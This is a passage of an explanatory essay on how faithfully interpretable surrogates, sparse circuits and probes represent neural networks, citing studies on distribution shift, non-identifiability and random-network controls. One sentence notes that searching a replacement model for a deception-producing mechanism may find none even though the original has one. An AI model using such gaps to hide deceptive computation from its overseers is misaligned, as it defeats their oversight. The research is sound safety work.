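Sparse models are also expensive. In a post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team says the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models directly this way. Barez and colleagues report that sparser models are easier to interpret but perform worse, and that larger models improve this trade-off. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

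A small circuit that performs the task may still misrepresent the sparse model it came from. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiments and gives four lines of evidence that the extraction procedure produces unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. One way to avoid this problem is to study a weight on all kinds of text instead of one task, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* does with an automated procedure based on language models.

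Barez and colleagues also discuss replacements that describe operations. A sparse mixture of linear transforms imitates an MLP by choosing a few matrices for each input. In clock-like arithmetic, for example, one matrix might represent the rotation that corresponds to adding 3. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have an adjustable curve on every connection, and each unit adds up the curves that lead to it, much like an additive surrogate. Symbolic regression can turn each curve into a formula. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that these networks work at the size of large language models.

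No comparable method yet turns the MLPs of a large language model into readable code. The addition features come closest, since a single line of code could specify when one is active. This was possible because the researchers could list every input in a small domain, which they can't do for features that respond to harmful requests or unfamiliar names.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the question of how to tell whether a readable replacement works the same way as the original model. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so a replacement may contain features and circuits that do not exist in the original.

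The reverse error could be more dangerous. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism that produces deceptive answers and find none, the original model may still have one. The mechanism may be in the error terms, the attention patterns, or a part of the computation that the replacement performs differently.

A CLT's sparsity penalty can favour the wrong mechanism. Suppose that in the original model a feature for Copenhagen activates a feature for Denmark several layers later, which then raises the probability of the word "Denmark". The CLT can produce the same MLP outputs by letting the Copenhagen feature write directly to the later layer. This lowers the penalty because only one feature is active instead of two, but it removes the intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues saw a related difference on a prompt about Copenhagen. The graph made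 with separate transcoders for each layer contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this. They acknowledge that the CLT would be unfaithful if this reinforcement happens in the original model.

Barez and colleagues propose two remedies. One is interchange intervention, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the replacement predicts. For example, one network might compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and another as 2ReLU(x) − x. They agree on every input, so D is zero. But if researchers run both on x = 0.3 and insert the value of ReLU(x) from a run on x = 0.8, the first network outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 1.3, which shows that they compute |x| differently. Researchers can also use such comparisons as a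 training objective, so that the replacement learns to respond to changes as the original does.

For this test, researchers must decide which internal value in the replacement corresponds to which one in the original, and the test covers only the exchanges they try. Chlenski and colleagues likewise recommend validating a surrogate at the level where people intend to use it. They found that two language models could make similar predictions or have similar mechanisms and still depend on different parts of a prompt.

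The other proposal is to prove a limit on how much the internal computations can differ when the reconstruction error is small. Agreement between the outputs alone can't guarantee such a limit, because in the |x| example the error is zero and the computations still differ. A useful theorem would need further assumptions, such as close agreement at many points inside the network or restrictions on how each component can compute its output.

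## Testing g on inputs it was not fitted to

On [−1, 1], the best quadratic approximation to |x|, 3/16 + 15x²/16, has an R² fidelity of 0.94. But at x = 3, where |x| is 3, it gives 8.6. Over the whole of [−3, 3] its R² is −5.8, so a constant would be a far better surrogate. Testing the quadratic on a million new inputs from [−1, 1] would not reveal this failure, because its R² on them would still be 0.94.

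Refitting on the wider interval still leaves the quadratic inaccurate on some inputs. The best quadratic on [−3, 3] has an R² of 0.94 over that whole interval but only 0.19 on [−1, 1], and it gives 25.9 at x = 9.

Testing g on held-out inputs from the same distribution as the fitting data shows whether g has overfit. It doesn't show whether g still matches f on new kinds of input, such as patients from another hospital or sentences longer than any in the fitting data. g has to be tested on those separately, because people often study a surrogate to predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tried.

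### Simplified transformers and nested brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the problem in transformers. The researchers trained models that were tiny even for the time on sequences of brackets of 20 types, in which every bracket closes in the right order and at most 10 are open at once. The number open at any point is the nesting depth. The test was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open and identifying its type.

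Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer. The first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second appeared to use that depth to attend back to the matching bracket. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. It gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Here each query and key was a list of 32 numbers.

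Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. Projection kept only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys. Clustering replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest group. One-hot attention gave all the weight to the highest-scoring token. They computed the directions and groups from 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. The table compares the original with two of the simplified versions on test sets of 20,000 sequences. A structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their types.

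| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Projection to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Almost perfect | Considerably different | Close match |
| Greater depth, up to 20 | About 75% | Considerably different | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The network handles new structures almost perfectly, but the four-dimensional version suggests that it handles them badly. The one-hot version overestimates how well the network does on deep nesting.

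The errors suggest that projection fails because it loses some of the detail that separates one depth from another. Matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them, and the queries and keys strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even. The projected version keeps this information but often attends to a bracket whose depth is off by two. One-hot attention instead departs from the original model by avoiding some of its errors. On deep sequences, the original often gives the correct bracket the most weight but also spreads weight over others, and one-hot attention removes this spread.

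Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the projection to deeper sequences might help, but they point out that a feature can matter a great deal for unfamiliar inputs while accounting for little of the variation. The squared-deviation integral has the same weakness. Leaving out a part of f that accounts for 1 per cent of its variance lowers R² by only 0.01, even if that part determines f's output in all the hard cases.

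An ordinary held-out test would have exposed the projection's failure on unseen structures, which makes that failure less alarming. Ten brackets can form only 42 structures, but twenty can form 16,796, so long sequences almost never repeat a structure from training. The test set of seen structures therefore contained only short sequences, the longest with 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, almost all of its sequences had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. Only the results for greater depth concern inputs that the training distribution could not produce.

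### Code completion

The same researchers then trained somewhat larger models, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character of Java functions. They projected the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

The gap depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them. It was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in another language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next.

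These figures include only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was lower overall on the characters it got wrong, but the gap between languages was generally smaller.

Some changes of input caused no detectable gap. Agreement was about the same on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because brackets in real code are easier to guess from the surrounding text. On SCAN, a dataset of simple commands such as "turn thrice", there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small one when sequences were longer than in training. A surrogate that still matches the network after one kind of change may therefore fail to match it after another, so researchers need to test each kind that matters to them.

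### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated these experiments on a large language model. The closest evidence comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), which studied GPT-2 Small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The simplified model was a circuit that keeps the most important 5 per cent of the connections between components and overwrites the rest with values from a different prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection overwritten.

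In one task, a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. A circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on new prompts of that kind, but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, testing the circuit found on each variant on the other. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in seven. About three-quarters of the pairs came from the box task, so these proportions may not hold for other tasks.

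They also found that fitting to both kinds of input can narrow such a gap. In the eight-billion-parameter model, a circuit found on addition problems scored −0.17 on the box task, while one found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition. This helps only if the researcher knows in advance which kinds of input to include.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which many replacement models use, have a related problem. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that these tools build their outputs from directions that were useful on the training text, but a change of input, such as a switch to another language, can rotate the directions that the model mainly uses.

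Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions, with 90 per cent of their squared length along one direction, and the surrogate keeps only that direction, losing the other 10 per cent. If new inputs rotate the main direction by an angle θ, the loss grows by 0.8 sin²θ, so a 30-degree rotation raises it to 30 per cent. Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for any number of dimensions. They propose rotating the surrogate's directions to match a sample of the new hidden states and then refitting them, while leaving each feature's activations unchanged. They report that this matched or beat full retraining on the new data in tests of whether the features cause the model's outputs. But changing a feature's direction can change its effect, so someone still has to check the old labels.

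*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Across a population of small models, attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones. The patterns were predictive even when experiments suggested that they hindered models from following the rule. This kind of prediction requires comparing many similar models, which someone studying a single large network can't do.

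### When a local explanation constrains the rest of f

A local surrogate raises the same question on a smaller scale. According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, what a reader can conclude about f at other inputs from its slope at x₀ depends on what the reader already knows about f.

They represent this knowledge as a class F of functions to which f must belong. Learning the output f(x₀) reduces F to a smaller set, and learning the explanation reduces it again:

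F_predict = the functions h in F with h(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the functions h in F_predict that have the same explanation at x₀ as f

An explanation is informative if F_explain has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict. To measure this complexity, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds how well the best function in the set can match the labels, and averages the result over many draws. An explanation that leaves the complexity unchanged may rule out some functions, but the remaining ones can fit arbitrary values at other inputs as well as before.

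If F contains only linear functions with bounded coefficients, the output and slopes at x₀ determine f completely, so the explanation is as informative as possible. If F instead contains all polynomials with values between −1 and 1, the slopes are uninformative. For almost any finite set of other inputs and any choice of values there in that range, some polynomial in F has the required output and slopes at x₀ and comes as close as we like to the chosen values. The slopes are also uninformative if F contains all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1.

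The slopes become informative again if we limit the polynomials' degree and coefficients, or if we require that the gradient is never larger than some number α and changes by at most β per unit of distance. For example, suppose f(0.5) = 0.5, the slope there is 1, and α and β are both 2. Without the slope, a reader knows only that f(0.6) is between 0.3 and 0.7. With it, the range narrows to 0.59–0.61, because f can differ from its tangent line by at most βd²/2 at distance d. This margin grows to 1 at a distance of 1.

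The limit on how fast the gradient changes is essential, because with a limit only on the gradient's size, f could have a slope of 1 within a tiny interval around x₀ and any permitted slope outside it. This is a problem for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off. The slope of |x| also jumps at zero, so no value of β bounds how fast it changes, and the positive result for smooth functions doesn't apply.

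A developer can also make the explanation informative by stating how far it applies. Günther and colleagues show that slopes become informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients if the explanation includes a radius around x₀ and a limit on how quickly the slopes change within it. For f(x) = |x|, a reader who knows that the slope at 0.5 is 1 and does not change within a distance of 0.5 knows f exactly between 0 and 1. However, someone has to study f across the whole region to establish that the claim is true.

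This result concerns what a reader is entitled to conclude, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem concerns how badly one fixed surrogate can fit elsewhere. Its standard for an informative explanation is demanding. An anchor, for example, is a rule that marks out a region, together with the share of that region the network puts in the same class as x₀. If F contains decision trees of any depth, an anchor with a share of 95 per cent counts as uninformative, because a deep tree can still produce any values at a finite set of inputs. An explanation that is uninformative in this technical sense can still be useful for predicting typical cases, since the network will put a case drawn at random from the anchor's region in the same class as x₀ 95 per cent of the time.

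### Fitting to the worst case

Instead of fitting g to one distribution and hoping that it works on others, one can fit it to a whole set of distributions. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, choose the surrogate whose error is smallest under the most damaging shift:

g* = argmin over g in G of max over δ in Δ of E[ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))]

The average is over inputs x from the original distribution, δ is a shift added to every input, and Δ is the set of shifts that g should withstand. The researchers limit both the change to any one feature and the total change, which favours shifts that alter only a few features.

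This problem is hard to solve directly, so the method allows each input its own worst shift, which gives an upper limit on the error. For a linear surrogate, the algorithm repeatedly finds the shift that most increases the error at an input, then adjusts g to reduce that error. For a rule-based surrogate, it samples shifts and uses the worst one.

The method also limits how far g can misstate the effect of changing a single feature. Suppose the average absolute error is at most ε even when every input gets its worst shift. If we change one feature by an amount that Δ allows, the changes in g and f differ by at most 2ε on average, because g is off by at most ε on average both before and after the change. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee when two features are always equal in the data, since g may then use one where f uses the other.

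Making g robust to shifts can make it much less faithful on the original inputs. Take f(x) = |x| with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. The best line is g(x) = x, with an R² of 1. Let Δ contain shifts of up to one unit to the left. At the largest shift, the inputs cover [−1, 0] and the squared error of g(x) = x averages 4/3. The line with the smallest worst-case error is the flat line g(x) = 1/2. Its average squared error is 1/12 under every shift in Δ, but its R² on the original inputs is 0, and it doesn't show how the output depends on x.

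Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of defendants on bail from two states, school students from two districts and patients from two counties. For each dataset, they fitted surrogates for a five-layer network on one group and tested them on the other. The table gives each surrogate's rate of agreement with the network, first on the group it was fitted to and then on the other group. LIME, SHAP and the last two surrogates consist of several local models, each applied to the inputs nearest to it. MUSE produces nested rules.

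| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Worst-case fit, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Worst-case fit, one set of rules | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| Worst-case fit, several logistic regressions | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
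| Worst-case fit, several sets of rules | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

The worst-case surrogates lost much less agreement on the new group. However, a surrogate can lose little agreement and still match the network poorly. The single logistic regression for the school data lost none, but it matched the network on only 57 per cent of students in each group. With two classes, a surrogate that always gave the network's more common answer would match it at least half the time.

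Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that their method does not reduce ordinary fidelity. On the fitting group, the versions with several local models matched or beat the alternatives in every case except the health data, where the logistic regressions scored 0.82 and SHAP 0.83. They attribute the lower scores of the single models to using one model for all inputs. However, they did not fit the same kinds of surrogate without the worst-case requirement, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that requirement lowers fidelity. Within a fixed surrogate class, the requirement can't improve average fidelity on the distribution used for fitting, because no function in the class can beat the one with the smallest average error there. How much the requirement lowers fidelity depends on the class and on how wide a set of shifts the researcher chooses.

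### A test procedure

A researcher should set aside test inputs before fitting g, keeping related cases, such as scans of the same patient, on the same side of the split. The error on these inputs, with its confidence interval, shows how well g matches f under the original p. Günther and colleagues cite evidence that a provider can choose a surrogate that makes a network look better than it is, so whoever relies on g should help choose the test inputs.

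The next step is to name the shifts that matter for the intended use, such as older patients, a different hospital or longer sentences, and measure the error separately under each one. Reporting D as well as R² helps, because R² can fall when f varies less on the new inputs, even if D stays the same. Refitting the surrogate to each shift gives a useful baseline. The original quadratic for |x| has an R² of −5.8 on [−3, 3], but a refitted one reaches 0.94, so the failure comes from extrapolation, not from the choice of a quadratic. If the refitted surrogate also did badly, the researcher would need a different class of surrogate.

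Rai and colleagues compared each circuit with one found on the new variant itself. Because small differences may be due to chance, they counted a circuit as failing only if it fell short by more than the variation from resampling the test sets.

Tests on named shifts can miss failures nobody anticipated, and random tests can easily miss a disagreement that occurs on one input in 1,000. The researcher should therefore search for the largest residuals. An algorithm can start from a real input and make small changes that increase the squared residual, within limits that keep the input realistic, until no further change increases it. If g is a tree, it has no useful gradient, so the algorithm has to try random changes and keep those that increase the residual.

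A single search can miss the largest error. For the quadratic on [−1, 1], a search that starts at x = 0.5 stops at about 0.53, where the error is 0.08, and misses the error of 0.19 at x = 0. Starting from many different inputs reduces this risk, but even a long search gives only a lower bound on the largest error. If the researcher uses the inputs found by the search to improve g, the new version needs a new search.

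The report on g should state which inputs g covers, how large an error to expect, which shifts it passed and failed, and the worst case found. For the quadratic, the error is at most 0.19 for x between about −1.07 and 1.07 and grows without limit outside that range. The range is harder to describe when there are many inputs, because separate limits on each feature would still allow combinations that were never tested.

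Anyone who can still run f can check g on each new input by comparing its output with f's. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tests a similar check for sparse autoencoders in an image classifier. The check measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error relative to the variance, which requires no correct labels, and stops using the autoencoder's features when this ratio is too high. On one set of photographs the ratio was about 1.93, equivalent to an R² of −0.93, and using the features made classification worse. For a surrogate of a whole network, a large difference between the two outputs on a new patient is a reason not to use g to explain that patient's result. A small difference is weaker evidence that g's explanation is right, since g and f can give the same output at one input and still respond differently when that input changes.

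## What a close match shows about how the network works

Selection sort and insertion sort both put a list of numbers in order. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it with the second, and so on. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each number back to its place among the numbers before it. Both produce the same sorted list for every input, so D between them is 0 for any weighting distribution p.

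The steps differ, however. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, selection sort has reached 1, 2, 4, 3 after two rounds, while insertion sort has reached 1, 3, 4, 2. On a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500. Suppose a network sorts by selection and its surrogate g sorts by insertion. Then g has an R² fidelity of 1 and is easy to read, but someone who used it to work out how many comparisons the network makes, or what the network would output if stopped after two rounds, would get the wrong answer.

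In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. In the sorting example, g has only behavioural faithfulness.

### What the outputs can answer

Many questions about a network concern only its outputs. For example, a doctor might ask what the network would predict if a patient's blood pressure were lower. The answer is the network's output at another input, and g can approximate it if g is close to f at both inputs. Outputs are also enough to find the cases a network gets wrong, or to check whether it treats two groups of people differently.

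Engineers need to know a network's mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from input to output, to predict what will happen if they remove a component or compress the network. Someone who asks why a network gave an answer may be asking about this mechanism or only about how the outputs depend on the inputs. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which changes to the application would have reversed the decision, which can be learned from the network's outputs. An investigator may want to know which internal steps produced a dangerous answer, so that engineers can change them.

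A network's outputs rule out some mechanisms. If changing x₂ alone changes the output, the network must carry information about x₂ from the input to the output. But a network whose output doesn't depend on x₂ may still compute something from x₂ in one unit and cancel it in another.

### Explanations as answers to queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a framework that covers both kinds of question. A researcher makes three choices:

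- a probability distribution μ over queries, where a query is any question about the network that has a definite answer
- a class of surrogates
- an error measure d, which compares the surrogate's answer with the network's

A query can be "What does the network output at x?" or "What would it output if someone set this unit to 0?" The risk of a surrogate g is its average error over the queries:

L(g) = E[d(network's answer to q, g's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ

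The residual risk is the lowest risk any surrogate in the class can achieve. If it is high, no explanation of the chosen form answers the queries well. The task is identifiable if the surrogates that achieve the lowest risk differ only in ways the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

The squared-deviation integral is the case in which every query asks for an output. Let each query be "What does the network output at x?", with x drawn from p. The network's answer is f(x) and the surrogate's is g(x). If d is the squared difference, then

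L(g) = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² p(x) dx = D(f,g)

Residual risk and identifiability are separate. For |x| on [−1, 1] and the class of lines, the residual risk is 1/12. The task is identifiable because only the flat line achieves that risk, but that line is useless. If a network outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁, the residual risk is zero, but the task is not identifiable because any two coefficients that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Similarly, if a network sorts lists and the class contains sorting programs, insertion sort and selection sort both have zero risk. Testing them on more lists will never distinguish them, because they give the same output for every list.

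A researcher can break a tie by shrinking the class or by adding queries. Shrinking the class can decide the result by assumption, since insertion sort will be chosen if it is the only program allowed. *The Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report such restrictions so that readers can treat them as assumptions instead of findings. Adding queries brings in new evidence. If the tied surrogates have answered every query so far exactly, extra queries can rule some of them out but can't add others to the tie.

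### Queries about interventions

*The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. Three candidate explanations keep A alone, B alone, or both, and fix any unit they leave out at 0. Intervening on a unit that a candidate leaves out doesn't change that candidate's output.

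| Query | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three candidates match the network on the first two rows, which cover only outputs. On the other four rows, each single unit gives two wrong answers, while the pair gets all four right.

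Preferring the simplest explanation before the interventions would have eliminated the correct candidate, because it is larger, and left a tie between A alone and B alone. No rule that treats the two units alike can break that tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Even interventions can mislead if there are too few of them. If someone sets only A to 0 when X is 1, the output does not change because B still carries the value. They may conclude that the network does not use A. Testing B alone in the same way would suggest that the network does not use B either. Researchers have found that removing an apparently important component from a language model sometimes changes little because other components compensate.

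### When several explanations remain

In the two-unit example, we knew which interventions to try. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every possible explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit (a part of the network) on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every unit in each of those 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

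One unit can have two readings. If a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count every activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. A reading also has to be consistent with the rest of the circuit. Suppose the only other unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is an AND gate, and the network computes XOR by outputting the first unit minus twice the second. We can then read the first unit as OR, because XOR is "OR but not AND". We can't read it as AND, because both units would be false for the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, although the network's outputs for these differ. The 45,000 readings are those that passed this kind of check.

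Méloux and colleagues also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's intermediate values might be. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs. They found 159 placements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network runs two different algorithms.

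Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left less of the network unused.

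These counts probably overstate the number of explanations that differ in an interesting way. Two circuits that differ by one connection count as two, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are few ways to distinguish the candidates. Nobody can run the same search on a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' outputs. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

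Whether it matters that several explanations remain depends on what the explanation is for. If they all predict the same effect for a change that an engineer plans to make, the engineer can use any of them. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If the explanations disagree about the change, making it in a copy of the network will rule some of them out. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of whichever one the method happened to find.

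This is a problem even for people who believe that each network has one true mechanism. The network performs one series of multiplications and additions, but an explanation leaves most of these out, and there may be several equally accurate ways to do that.

### Comparing with random networks

An interpretability method may also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to pass by chance.

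The equivalent control for a network is to give it random weights, run the same method on it, and compare the results. If the explanation of the trained network scores no better than explanations of random ones, the score is not evidence that training produced the mechanism in question. Repeating this with many random networks gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

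With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. People often take a successful probe as evidence that the language model has learned the property.

| Property | Language model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 random networks |
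|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better at every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Much better, even before the first layer | Better by the final layers |

On film reviews, probes of a random network did much better than guessing, probably because such a network still gives each word its own list of numbers. A probe can use these to learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews, so the probe itself learns the distinction that its users attribute to the network. The trained network may still contain this information, but the probe's success can't show that training put it there.

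In the test on places, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that it assigns to tokens before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. The layers with random weights lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore appear to add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

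*The Dead Salmons* also cites studies that used other methods to find plausible explanations of random networks, including heat maps of important pixels, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits.

When g is a surrogate for the whole network, the random networks used as a control also compute definite functions, which g may describe correctly. Suppose a linear surrogate has an R² fidelity of 0.92 for a trained network and about 0.95 for random networks of the same design. The surrogate still predicts the trained network's outputs well, but its high fidelity is no evidence that training produced a simple rule.

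Beating random networks is an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges, and passing it would not help anyone choose between insertion sort and selection sort. Other controls address narrower questions. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether those layers matter, and using a partly trained copy of the network shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. Most of these controls take little compute because they need no retraining.

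### Rudin's objection

Some researchers think approximating a network is the wrong project, at least when its decisions affect people's lives. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the network 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't rely on any of them. Rudin advises training a readable model from the start and using it to make the decisions.

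The first half of this argument is right about outputs, because a hospital can use g and stop using f if g is readable and D is zero on every input that matters. But as the sorting example shows, g still would not reveal how f computes its outputs.

Rudin's main example shows that a surrogate can also be wrong about which inputs a model uses. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused the system of bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

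For example, let f = x₁², with x₁ uniform on [−1, 1], and let x₂ = |x₁|. The best linear surrogate is g = x₂ − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. Its coefficient is 0 for x₁, the only input f uses, and 1 for x₂, which f doesn't use. This happens because a linear function of x₁ can't fit the curve x₁², while a linear function of x₂ can approximate it well. Anyone who can run f could find the mistake by changing x₂ alone, but people outside the company that owns a model often can't do this.

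### Models that are useful though false

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that science relies on false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law is close to the truth in a wide range of conditions, and learning it helps people understand gases.

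Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute a different function from the network and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that they can still provide real understanding. A good idealisation makes a model simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no important difference, and leaves out some real influences so that one pattern stands out. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. Fleisher argues that LIME's local linear surrogates can do the same for a network.

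This works only if the false part of the model does not affect the answer. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealisation, but asks what separates acceptable idealisations from deceptive ones. One example is a model of nitrogen pollution that a Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

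ProPublica's surrogate may have had the same fault. Fitting age with a straight line would be harmless for ranking people roughly by score, but it can mislead a test of whether race has an effect of its own, because the model can attribute to race whatever part of age's effect the line misses.

A zero coefficient in LIME does not by itself show that a feature is unimportant. LIME keeps only a fixed number of features, so if the limit is five, the sixth gets a zero however much it matters. The flat line for |x| would likewise give x a zero coefficient, even though |x| depends on x. Fleisher takes a zero to mark a feature that makes no important difference, but he also requires the surrogate to be empirically adequate, meaning that it has high fidelity on the inputs in question. He concedes that current methods often give conflicting results and that successful uses of them may be rare.

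So the reply refutes the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding. But to show that a particular surrogate does, we still have to check that its errors are irrelevant to the question it is meant to answer.

### Measuring what the surrogate misses

Another reply to Rudin is that users who can run both functions can see every case where g is wrong. If the two agree on 90 per cent of 1,000 decisions, users would set aside g's explanation in about 100 cases and keep it in the rest. They can also report the average error, the largest error found and the groups in which errors are common.

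This answers the objection for questions about outputs, if users can run f on inputs they choose. The answer is much weaker for a defendant who sees one decision or an auditor who sees a few. Even in the 900 cases where the outputs agree, g may rely on a different input than f does, as x₂ − 1/6 does when it approximates x₁². Users have to change the inputs one at a time to find that out, and they have to intervene inside the network to learn about its mechanism.

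### Readable models trained directly

Rudin's alternative avoids these problems. If a court uses a short list of rules, the steps in that list are the ones that produced the decision. Other lists may predict equally well, but there is no doubt about which one the court used.

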